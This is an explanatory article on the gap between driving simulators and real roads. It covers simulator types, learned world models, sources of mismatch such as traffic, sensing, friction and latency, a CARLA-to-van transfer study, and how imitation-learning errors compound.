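# The reality gap in learned driving: why policies tuned in a simulator fail on real roads, and how to tell where a model cannot be trusted

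## Driving policies, simulators and the reality gap

The reality gap in automated driving is the difference between what a simulator produces and what happens in the corresponding situation on a real road. A simulator here means any program used in place of a real road, and every simulator is inaccurate in some way. Developers still rely on them heavily. When Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, announced its latest simulator in February, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver and billions of miles in simulation. An error in the simulator can therefore make a car drive wrongly or cause tests to miss a fault.

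### What a driving policy does

A driving policy is the learned controller of an automated vehicle, which maps what the vehicle has observed to the next action or to a planned path for the next few seconds. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, list the usual inputs: camera images, the car's own motion, a map and the intended route, and in some designs radar, laser scans (lidar) and sound. The outputs are steering angles and accelerations. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a compact example called conditional imitation learning (CIL), in which a network takes an image, measurements from the car and a high-level command such as "turn left", and directly returns an action.

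An *end-to-end* driving policy is one jointly trained network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. In the older *modular* design, perception software detects a cyclist ahead, localisation works out where the car is, prediction forecasts where the cyclist will be in three seconds, planning chooses a path that leaves enough room, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can read what passes between the modules, so if the car brakes for no reason, they can find out which module failed. But Nebot and Berrio Perez warn that engineers may spend years adding rules for rare situations and never finish. Joint training avoids much of this rule-writing because it uses errors in the final output to adjust every part of the network at once, but the network's inner workings are hard to inspect.

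Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between the modular and end-to-end approaches. The company trains its components jointly, but they also output readable objects and road layouts, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. The choice of design matters for the reality gap mainly because it determines how much a simulator has to get right. A planner that works from a list of objects needs simulated traffic that moves plausibly, while an end-to-end policy also needs convincing camera images.

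Products also differ in who deals with the policy's mistakes. In driver assistance, a person sits at the wheel, watches the road and must take over at once if something goes wrong. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) may drive the whole trip, but the driver remains responsible. In driverless operation nobody is there to take over, so the vehicle has to detect its own problems and respond to them. On the six-level scale of the engineering body SAE, supervised systems are Level 2 and Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the idea of improving an assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit". Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Still, supervised miles are weaker evidence in one respect, because many errors end in a takeover instead of a crash, and someone then has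 to work out what the car would have done by itself.

### Why developers simulate

Training usually has two stages. In *imitation learning*, developers record situations and what human drivers did in them, then adjust the policy until its actions are close to the human ones. The resulting policy handles ordinary traffic well but does less well in rare situations, because the recordings contain few examples of them and the human drivers may not have behaved consistently in those examples. In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, the policy tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards actions that score well. This trial and error takes place in a simulator because it would endanger pedestrians on real roads. Waymo also uses events from the road in training, and runs each revised version of its driving system through the simulator again before release.

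The case for testing in simulation rests on how rare serious failures are. The United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a notice from the federal road-safety regulator. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, worked out what a rate like that means for road tests. Suppose a car has a fatal failure with probability F in each mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than F, a tester has to drive until that chance has dropped to 5%, which gives

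n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), or roughly 3/F.

Showing that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than the human rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% is harder and would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

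Fleets have since grown beyond the hundred cars. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported in late October that Waymo had passed 300 million driverless miles. But the calculation assumes that the driving software stays the same, and developers keep changing it. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a software change can require new evidence, and no company is going to drive another 275 million miles before each release. Road tests also expose other people to the failures they are meant to find. In a simulator, a team can run the same near-collision a thousand times in parallel, with the old software and the new, without putting anyone at risk.

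### Three kinds of simulator

In *hand-built* simulators, engineers have programmed the roads, vehicle physics, sensors and traffic. CARLA, probably the best known in research, renders whole towns with simulated cameras and lidar. MetaDrive assembles road maps from standard blocks and gives up visual detail for speed, which suits reinforcement learning because a policy may need millions of practice steps. The other cars mostly follow simple rules or replay recorded paths. A common rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, judge that such rules reproduce aggregate traffic but capture the variety of individual drivers poorly.

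Another approach reconstructs the scene of a recorded drive in three dimensions, so that the test car can take a somewhat different path and still receive matching camera views. One popular technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. The result looks like the real street because it is built from recordings of it, but it contains only what the recording car's sensors picked up. Waymo notes that the picture breaks down when the simulated route strays too far from the original.

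A *world model* is a simulator learned from data that predicts what follows from the scene so far and an action. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo has trained it further to produce camera and lidar data together. Engineers can control it with the car's driving inputs, the placement of roads and traffic, or a written prompt, and the company has shown it generating a tornado and an elephant in the road. A world model can generate scenes that were never recorded, but there may be nothing to check them against, because there is no real footage to compare and nobody wrote down the model's physics. Waymo's announcement includes videos but no accuracy figures.

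### States, rewards and horizons

We use notation from reinforcement learning to reason about how model errors affect a policy. We divide time into steps of a tenth of a second.

- s is the state: everything about the scene that bears on what happens next, such as the position and speed of each road user.
- a is the action: a steering angle and an acceleration, or a short planned path.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition model: the probability that state s′ follows if the car takes action a in state s. The road has a true P, which nobody can write down. A simulator supplies a substitute, P̂.
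- r is the reward for one step, for example a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for a collision.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The policy's *return* is the discounted total of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the policy is trained to maximize the average return. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon* because it is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving, and with γ = 0.999 it is 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. A longer horizon lets a policy learn that changing lanes now avoids a wait behind a bus later, but it also requires the simulator to stay accurate for longer.

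A real car never has the full state. It has sensor readings, and as Rahmani and colleagues note, it has to infer other road users' intentions from their movements and the context. In this notation, the reality gap consists of the difference between P̂ and P, plus any difference between the simulator and the road in how a state turns into sensor readings.

### Open and closed loops, and two kinds of uncertainty

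In an *open-loop* test, developers feed recorded data to the policy and compare its outputs with, for example, what the human driver did. The images are real and the test is cheap, but the policy's outputs don't affect what happens next. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. In a replay, the policy can brake or swerve, but the recorded traffic doesn't respond. In a *closed-loop* test, braking slows the simulated car, the driver behind reacts, and the next set of sensor readings reflects both. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which the two methods disagreed about which inputs cause failures. Outside road tests, closed-loop testing requires a simulator, so the method that better resembles driving is also more exposed to the reality gap.

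*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy is trained on and those it is used in. For example, if a policy trained on sunny streets in Phoenix has to drive through snow that hides the lane markings, the snowy images are *out of distribution* for it. Moving from a simulator to the road is also a distribution shift, even in the same weather.

The uncertainty in a prediction has two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variation in the events themselves. When a traffic light turns amber, the car ahead may brake or drive on, and even a model with unlimited data on amber lights could only give a probability, because drivers differ and the same driver does not always do the same thing. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of examples, and it is the kind that marks where a model cannot be trusted. If the training data contain no mobile cranes with a boom reaching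 out over the cab, the model's forecast of how one will swing through a junction is unreliable, though a few hundred recordings might fix it. The two kinds are easy to confuse in practice, because a wide spread of predictions at the amber light may be right, while a narrow, confident prediction about the crane may be badly wrong.

### The reality gap and its two harms

The term "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, which breeds robot controllers by repeated selection and mutation. Evolution takes thousands of trials, so researchers wanted to run them in simulation. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, tested this on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They evolved small neural networks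 in a simulator built from measurements of the robot, then loaded the networks onto the real machine. The simulated sensors and motors had no noise in some runs, the measured amount in others and double that amount in the rest. For obstacle avoidance, the match between simulated and real behaviour averaged 6.2 out of 10 without noise, 8 with the measured noise and 6.8 with double. A light-seeking task gave the same pattern.

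The averages are weak evidence because each setting had only five runs, which the researchers scored by eye. The individual failures are more informative. One network from the noiseless simulator circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and it eventually hit things. Another network, from the noisiest simulator, relied on the extra noise to move forwards, and on the real robot it jittered from side to side and barely advanced. Jakobi and colleagues had found controllers that depended on something only the simulator contained, an early case of what later work calls model exploitation.

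With cars, such a mismatch can arise in many more places. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap in driving tests and separate six parts of a test that may be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the car's own position, the steering and braking, and the computer that runs the driving software. They also distinguish two ways the gap can make a test result wrong. A simulator that is easier than the road creates *false confidence*. If simulated drivers always make room for a merging car, a policy that pushes its way in will pass every test. A simulator can also produce *false alarms*, which are failures that do not happen in reality. If a rendering flaw makes a shadow look solid, the simulated car brakes hard and engineers spend time on a fault that the real car does not have.

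False confidence is more serious than a false alarm because it gives engineers no reason to investigate, so they may discover the error through a crash. Engineers who investigate a false alarm have a fair chance of recognising it, though a team that has chased too many may start dismissing real failures. The visible size of a discrepancy does not show whether it will cause either problem. A simulated street can look artificial and still produce the right test result, or look nearly perfect and mislead. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported measurements from more than one of four groups (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that even this coverage does not show which discrepancies change a test's result.

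## Where simulators and learned world models depart from the road

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts, and a simulator can be wrong about any of them. Improving one part does not fix the others. Researchers can rarely stage the same event both on a road and in a simulator, so they often study a simplification by comparing two simulator settings. Such a comparison shows how much the simplification can change a result, but not which setting is closer to the road.

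### Scenario

The scenario is the road layout, the surroundings and conditions such as the weather. Simulated roads tend to lack temporary or untidy features. Suppose roadworks close a lane and cones lead traffic across the centre line. A planner trained only on roads that match its map may follow the mapped lane into the closure, or stop at the cones and stay there.

*Dash2Sim* (2026) rebuilds scenes from ordinary dashcam videos, shot in 17 cities, as a test set called ROADWork4D. One learned planner, Diffusion Planner, scored 24.0 out of 100 on it and collided in 51.8% of scenes. *CaRL* (2025) reports scores of 85 to 90 for imitation-trained planners on nuPlan, a common benchmark made from recorded drives, though the comparison is rough because the planners differ. Faulty reconstruction might explain some of the collisions, since a rebuilt scene can sit 3 to 9 metres from its true place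 on the map. But a hybrid planner and a rule-based one did much better on the same scenes. The drives recovered from the videos also scored above 90 in 2,201 scenes when the researchers checked them against the rebuilt objects and an independent map. The learned planners therefore seem to cause most of the failures.

### Other road users

Replayed traffic does not respond to the test car, but *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes two kinds of traffic that do. One is controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and the other by SMART, a model trained on recordings of human drivers.

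An IDM car adjusts its speed but never leaves the centre of its lane, so it cannot cut in or edge over to make room. In one junction scene in *nuPlan-R* (2025), an IDM car always forces its way through, while a learned car in the same position yields. A policy trained only with IDM cars may learn to wait at every such junction because they never yield. It could also drive too boldly on a motorway, because no simulated car has ever cut in front of it.

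Changing the traffic also changes test scores. When nuPlan-R replaced IDM traffic with learned traffic, the score of a planner that uses the IDM dropped from 72.4 to 70.8 on one set of scenes and from 62.3 to 57.5 on another. Hagedorn and colleagues made a similar replacement for many planners in 2025. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), they found that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are and changes their ranking. The change in ranking is more worrying than the inflated scores because a developer comparing two versions of the software could release the worse one.

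The rulebook paper gives a partly different explanation for these changes. Some benchmark scores reward a planner for staying close to the recorded human path. Once the traffic reacts, it may block that path, and the planner loses points for a sensible detour. Learned traffic, which is also a model, resembles recorded driving more closely than IDM does, but the recordings do not show how those drivers would have responded to a machine that drives differently.

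### Sensing

Simulated cameras simplify light, surfaces and lenses. Simulated lidar approximates how rain weakens the beam, how strongly each material reflects it and which returns go missing. In a reconstructed scene, if a test turns a car from the recording around to face the vehicle under test, the simulator has to generate a front that the cameras never recorded.

*RECAST* (2026) tested how the rendering of other cars affects a camera-based planner called GTRS-Dense. In scenes from Waymo's public data, another car cut in front of the planner's car, approached it head-on or stood still facing it. Each 16-second run included 32 rounds of planning. The researchers kept the planner the same and changed only how the simulator drew the other car, and the outcomes changed. One flawed image can alter the planner's decision, which moves the camera and alters the next image. This makes it hard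 to tell after a collision whether the planner or the rendering was at fault. The researchers offer their own rendering method as the remedy, so they have an interest in the problem being serious, but because the planner was fixed, little else could have caused the difference.

### Localisation

A policy that uses a map needs the car's position and heading to line the map up with the camera view, and a simulator provides both exactly. Researchers commonly imitate real errors by adding random noise to these values, but *D2HDMap* (2026) criticises the many who train their models without noise, and others who use unrealistically small shifts in position and leave the heading exact.

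Small heading errors matter a lot at a distance. A 1° error shifts a mapped lane line sideways by almost 0.9 metres at 50 metres ahead, and a 2° error shifts it by about 1.7 metres, half the width of a typical lane. The car could then wrongly judge that a parked van is in its lane and swerve for no reason, or judge that an oncoming car is in the next lane when it is not.

Simulated positioning noise can be large and still unrealistic. *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026) simulates satellite positioning by taking the true position from a tenth of a second earlier and adding random offsets of up to 10 metres. If a simulator draws a fresh offset for each reading, software can average out much of the error. Near tall buildings, reflected signals can push a real estimate to the same side for many seconds, and averaging does not remove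 a steady offset. A policy might cope with 10 metres of random noise and still fail with a constant error of two metres. Research on the reality gap has rarely examined positioning errors. None of Lambertenghi and colleagues' 235 studies took localisation as its main aspect of the gap, though seven dealt with position estimates in some form.

### Vehicle dynamics and actuation

Simulators that produce realistic images often use very simple physics. *DecoupleGS* (2026) renders camera views in all directions from Gaussian splats, but moves the test car with a *kinematic bicycle model*. This model treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. It needs only the speed, the steering angle and the distance between the axles. It leaves out tyre forces, so the simulated car cannot skid.

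A car taking a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or 4.5 m/s², to stay on the road. Tyres on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of about 0.8, can supply roughly 7.8 m/s². On packed snow the coefficient is nearer 0.3 and the limit is about 2.9 m/s², so a real car would run wide. The bicycle model follows the bend on both surfaces, so training on it does not teach a policy to slow down for snow.

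Steering and pedals also add errors, because a real vehicle takes time to carry out a command and vehicles vary in how they respond to the same one.

### Onboard computing and delay

In conventional synchronous simulation, the simulated world pauses while the policy computes its next action, whereas traffic on a real road keeps moving. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) changes the simulation so that computation time affects how the car drives. If a computation takes longer than one simulation step, the car skips the decisions it has missed and holds the old steering, throttle and brake settings in the meantime.

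*SWIFT* (2026) applied delays of this kind on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 test routes in CARLA, and ran every route three times per delay. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the driving score was 75.6 and the car succeeded on 52.1% of the runs. At 500 milliseconds, the score was 50.2. At one second, in which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres, the score was 11.3 and the car succeeded on six of the 660 runs (0.91%). The delay also set the time between decisions, so the car both acted on old information and decided less often, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

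Engineers who do simulate a delay can easily make it too short. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a driving model called DriveVA on a real vehicle, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds for each plan. With the vehicle parked, the model's median computing time met the deadline. But when the researchers timed 622 plans from camera input to published plan during four drives, the 95th percentile missed it. Timing the model alone leaves out the handling of data before and after it, and a median doesn't show the slowest plans, which are the most likely to cause an accident. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that even a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure near the point where a car must brake.

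### World models that have mostly seen competent driving

Learned world models can also be wrong about all six parts, and their training data adds a further weakness. Human drivers rarely steer off the road or accelerate into the car ahead, so recordings contain very few reckless actions. A simulator has to predict the results of those actions too, because a policy in training will try them and a faulty policy under test may choose them. If the world model predicts a safe outcome for a dangerous action, the test gives false confidence in the policy.

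In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) found this problem in earlier driving world models. One of them, Vista, did not follow a steering command that should have taken the car off the road. To fix this, they added bad driving from CARLA, where crashes harm no one, to the training data. ReSim is a video generator that takes nine past frames and a planned path and produces the next four seconds of front-camera video. Its training set combined 4 million clips from online driving videos, 85,000 clips of expert driving with recorded paths, and 88,000 clips from CARLA.

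About half of the CARLA clips were hazardous. In these, a competent rule-based driver was in control for one second, and then a program took over and drove badly for four. The program turned by random amounts, forced its way into other lanes, or disabled the brakes and applied full throttle behind another car. ReSim thus learned what real streets look like mainly from real videos, and the consequences of bad actions mainly from CARLA.

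Yang and colleagues also trained a version without the CARLA clips, which makes their effect measurable:

| Test | Vista | ReSim without CARLA clips | ReSim with CARLA clips | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path error, recorded action given (lower is better) | 1.89 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Path error, no action given (lower is better) | 5.68 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| Choosing between two policies (higher is better) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 94.2 |

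The path error is the distance between the car's recorded path and the path a separate network estimated from each generated video. The test used 540 samples from Waymo's data, which ReSim had not seen in training. Even real video has an error of 0.58, because the network's estimates are imperfect. When the model received the recorded action, the CARLA clips roughly halved the error above that baseline, from 0.60 to 0.28. But the recorded actions are competent driving, so these two rows provide little evidence about bad driving.

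There was no real footage of bad actions to compare with, so Yang and colleagues asked 15 people to compare videos from the three models, with 40 questions each. Full ReSim won the most votes for both realism and following the commanded path. Viewers can judge whether a skid or crash looks plausible, but not whether the car would really have ended up there.

Choosing between policies is closer to the use that matters. The test used 300 difficult scenes, chosen because one of two driving policies failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each policy's plan, a second network scored the videos, and the higher score decided which plan to follow. Alone, the policies scored 47.7 and 47.2. Averaging their plans, without any world model, gave 66.8. ReSim without the CARLA clips gained only about 3 points over averaging, and the clips added another 4.4. The improvement is real, but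 choosing the better plan every time would have scored 94.2.

With this remedy, the world model may also learn CARLA's mistakes. If cars in CARLA slide or rebound wrongly after a collision, the generated videos can repeat the error and make it look more convincing. ReSim is also far too slow for reinforcement learning, taking two minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to produce four seconds of video.

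### Predicted motion that ignores friction

World models may also miss the forces behind a movement. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, distinguish *kinematic* prediction, which extrapolates motion from positions, speeds and accelerations alone, from *dynamic* prediction, which also accounts for mass, friction and contact. They suspected that current world models predict kinematically, and tested this on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains a policy on the model's predictions.

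The test body was a simulated two-legged walker in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The researchers multiplied the ground friction by 13 factors from 0.1 to 1.7, where 1 was the value used in training. For each factor they ran the trained policy 20 times in MuJoCo and 20 times in the world model. The world model received the first five observations and predicted the rest of a 64-step sequence, 1.6 seconds in all. For each sequence they computed

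E = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − kin(x̂ₜ)‖²

Here x̂ₜ is the walker's height and vertical speed at step t, T is the number of steps, and kin(x̂ₜ) is the state the walker would reach one step later at constant speed. Footfalls and slips change the walker's speed and so raise E. If a world model accounts for friction, its E should change when the friction does.

In MuJoCo the policy's reward fell from about 650 at a friction factor of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1, as the gait broke down. The world model's predicted motion stayed statistically flat over the whole range. Its largest average E was only 1.32 times its smallest, and the confidence intervals overlapped at every friction value. Schäfer and colleagues also fitted a line to log E against log friction. The slope was −0.009 for the world model (95% interval −0.096 to 0.082) and −0.220 for MuJoCo (−0.301 to −0.142). Two more world models, trained from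 different random starts, were also flat. When the researchers instead added noise to the walker's joint positions, E changed in both MuJoCo and the world model, so the world model did respond to some changes.

A model trained at one friction value has no chance to learn about others, so the researchers trained another model with a new friction value in each episode, drawn from the full range. Its slope was still close to zero, at −0.026, while the slope in MuJoCo with the new policy was −0.114. This control is weaker than the main result because the interval for the difference between the two slopes includes zero. The world model also had only five observations to work from, covering 125 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle of the walk. Even a perfect predictor might not recognise slippery ground that quickly.

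The larger limit is that the study tested only one family of world models on one simulated body, which was not a car. Schäfer and colleagues do cite related evidence from driving. In 2023 Zhai and colleagues gave a small network only the car's own motion, and it predicted recorded paths with an average error of 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for a planner with cameras. Schäfer and colleagues infer from this that driving planners mostly extrapolate motion. Zhai and colleagues blamed the benchmark, which seems at least as likely if most of its recorded paths are easy to extrapolate. Someone would need to run the friction test on driving world models to find out whether they have the walker's problem. If they do, a policy trained inside them would take a snowy bend at dry-road speed, as would one trained with the bicycle model.

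### From CARLA to a full-size van

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had to deal with several of these differences at once. They trained a policy in CARLA and used it to drive a full-size electric Ford van, without training it on any real driving.

The policy's input on the van was very different from its input in CARLA. In CARLA, its main input was a top-down map with 14 layers, including road, lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians, that was accurate and complete in every direction. The van had one forward-facing camera. Huang and colleagues used a ready-made network to label each part of the camera image, then projected the labels onto the ground as if it were flat. The resulting map covered a 20 by 20 metre square and had the right format, but it was inaccurate. In 200 CARLA frames, where the true map was available, the projected map marked 51% of the area as road when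 only 31% was. The overlap between the projected and true maps (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.35 for road and below 0.01 for lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights.

The policy's actions did not transfer directly to the van either. CARLA's default car has a wheelbase of 2.875 metres and a maximum steering angle of 70°, while the van has a wheelbase of 3.67 metres and a maximum of 38.5°. At half of full steering, the bicycle model gives a turning radius of about 4 metres for the CARLA car and more than 10 metres for the van. A policy that had learned to steer the CARLA car directly would therefore turn the van far too little. Huang and colleagues made the policy output a desired curvature κ and a desired speed instead. A controller then computes the steering angle as arctan(Lκ), where L is the wheelbase, and adjusts throttle and brakes to reach the speed. Calibrating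 the camera and controller for the van took about half an hour.

Introducing the new actions and the projected map together made training unstable, so the researchers trained with the new actions first and then switched to the projected map. Both changes lowered the success rate even inside CARLA. On ten test routes, it was 0.57 for the original policy, 0.37 with the new actions and 0.27 with both changes. Of the 30 final runs, 9 ended in a collision and 13 in a red-light violation. The original policy had a success rate of 0.20 when given the projected map without further training, so the adaptation recovered only a small part of the loss.

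On the road, the van succeeded in 18 of 20 trials of following another car, 16 of 20 trials of passing a stationary obstacle and 15 of 20 trials at a stop sign. These rates are higher than those in CARLA because the tasks were much easier. The researchers capped the speed at 15 km/h and ran all the trials in one city on one day, with a safety driver on board. The software also included an emergency brake for nearby obstacles, so the results reflect both the policy and the brake. A second policy, trained with a simpler reward, used the same camera and steering conversions but succeeded in only 14, 5 and 2 trials respectively. Converting the inputs and outputs made the transfer possible, but success also depended on what the policy had learned.

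Delay was less of an obstacle, since the onboard computation took 26.8 milliseconds per decision, within the 50 available. That figure excludes capturing the image and sending the command to the vehicle. One pass through a large vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, took 580 milliseconds on the same hardware. Huang and colleagues used such models only to compute rewards during training.

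Transferring the policy to new scenarios remained the hardest part. Huang and colleagues had trained it in one CARLA town, and its success rate fell to between 0 and 0.10 in four others. The original policy, with its perfect map and direct steering, did just as badly in those towns.

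## How small errors grow once a policy drives itself

A policy makes mistakes even in a perfect simulator, and in a closed loop each mistake changes what the policy sees next. Suppose a policy has learned from recordings of people who kept to the middle of the lane, and on a bend at 54 km/h it turns the front wheels half a degree too little. If the error lasts for one second, the bicycle model predicts that an ordinary car will be about a third of a metre off its line, with its heading wrong by 2.6°. The camera now shows the lane from a position and angle that rarely occur in the recordings, so the next steering angle is likely to be further off, and the view after that even less like the recordings. An open-loop test does not show this, because the next image always comes from the human's drive.

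*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the problem of small errors growing back to Pomerleau's 1988 work, an early attempt to train a network to drive by imitation.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this *compounding error* can get. The expert is the person or program that the policy imitates. Let ε be the average probability per step that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, in situations that the expert reaches. A run has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, mistakes would add at most εT to the expected cost. With feedback, the guarantee is only

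J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + εT²,

where J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the policy and π\* is the expert.

Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the run is therefore at most εT. After that mistake, the policy could do anything, so every later step may incur the maximum cost of 1. The expected extra cost of any single step is thus at most εT, and adding this up over T steps gives εT².

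If ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, independent errors would add 0.01 to the expected cost, while the bound allows an increase of 1, a hundred times as much. The expected cost would rise by 1 if one run in a hundred went wrong at the first step and stayed wrong for all 100 steps. For a run of 100 seconds, independent errors would add 0.1, while the bound allows 100.

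### When errors grow more slowly or faster

The bound describes a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems produce quadratic growth, but also show when growth is milder. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uεT. A driver who is a third of a metre off centre can usually steer back within a second or two, so u is often small. With u = 5, the ten-second example gives 0.05. But ε now means the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, so an expert's ability to recover helps only if the policy has learned to recover too.

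Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, derived a milder bound for plain imitation trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it gives the expert's action a lower probability. If the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same network at every step, the bound on how much worse the policy performs than the expert grows only linearly with the length of the run. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range, the bound does not grow at all. The proof assumes that the network can reproduce the expert exactly. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap between policy and expert.

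Error can also grow faster than quadratically when a policy controls steering. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a policy almost never matches the expert's exactly, and counting actions as right or wrong is no longer useful. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous, even if the system settles by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too few demonstrations to tell which one it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert, and copying the expert of one system destabilises the other.

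The proof shows that such systems exist, but cars may not be among them. It also covers only fairly simple policies, in which the action changes smoothly with the state and any random variation is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation works well if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. A policy may therefore learn more from recordings of slightly untidy driving than from recordings of perfect driving.

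In their simulations, error also grew less when the policy committed to several actions at a time, a practice called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives worst-case error growth of 2^H over H steps without chunks and (k+1)^(H/k) with chunks of k actions. Over ten steps, error can grow by a factor of 1,024 without chunks and 11 with chunks of ten. A policy that decides at every step, but from an observation k steps old, gets the same reduction, so deciding less often does not explain the benefit. Many driving policies already output a path several seconds long, but acting on old observations in traffic has its own drawbacks, as the delay tests on Bench2Drive showed.

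### Training on the policy's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers train a first policy on the expert's recordings, let it drive, and record the situations it gets into. The expert then gives the correct action for each one. The developers add these examples to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and repeat. The training data therefore includes the policy's own typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

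They tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A simple controller chose the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels, and a human player supplied the correct steering. With plain imitation, more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and the controller learned little from them about getting back from the edge. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them.

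DAgger also improves the guarantee. After enough rounds, the extra cost grows roughly as uεT, because training now reduces errors in the situations the policy reaches.

Using DAgger on a public road would mean letting a half-trained policy drift towards oncoming traffic to record the view from there. A human expert would also have to give steering angles for a car they are not steering. In a simulator, a rule-based driver that knows the exact position of every object can label each step automatically. Developers can also generate unusual situations there without following the whole DAgger procedure. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data for SimLingo, a driving model that works with images and language, included both safe and unsafe paths from the CARLA simulator.

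Developers therefore depend on simulators in large part because a policy needs to train on its own mistakes. This exposes the policy to the simulator's errors, since it learns to recover under the simulator's dynamics P̂ instead of the road's P. For example, a sharp correction learned with the bicycle model could spin a real car on snow.

### Growth inside a world model

World models have a feedback problem too. In training, a world model typically predicts what comes next from real past frames. In a long rollout, it has to use its own predictions as input instead. If its prediction of the braking of the car ahead is off by 0.1 m/s², the car's predicted position will be off by 5 metres after ten seconds, even with no other errors. Predicted frames may also be blurred or distorted in ways that real frames are not, which makes further errors more likely.

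Ross and colleagues cite a simple mathematical case, due to Kääriäinen. A predictor makes an error with probability ε when its input is the correct previous output. When it runs on its own outputs for T steps, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which is about εT²/2 when ε is small. With the earlier values of ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, this comes to 0.5 mistakes, compared with 0.01 if the predictor always received correct inputs.

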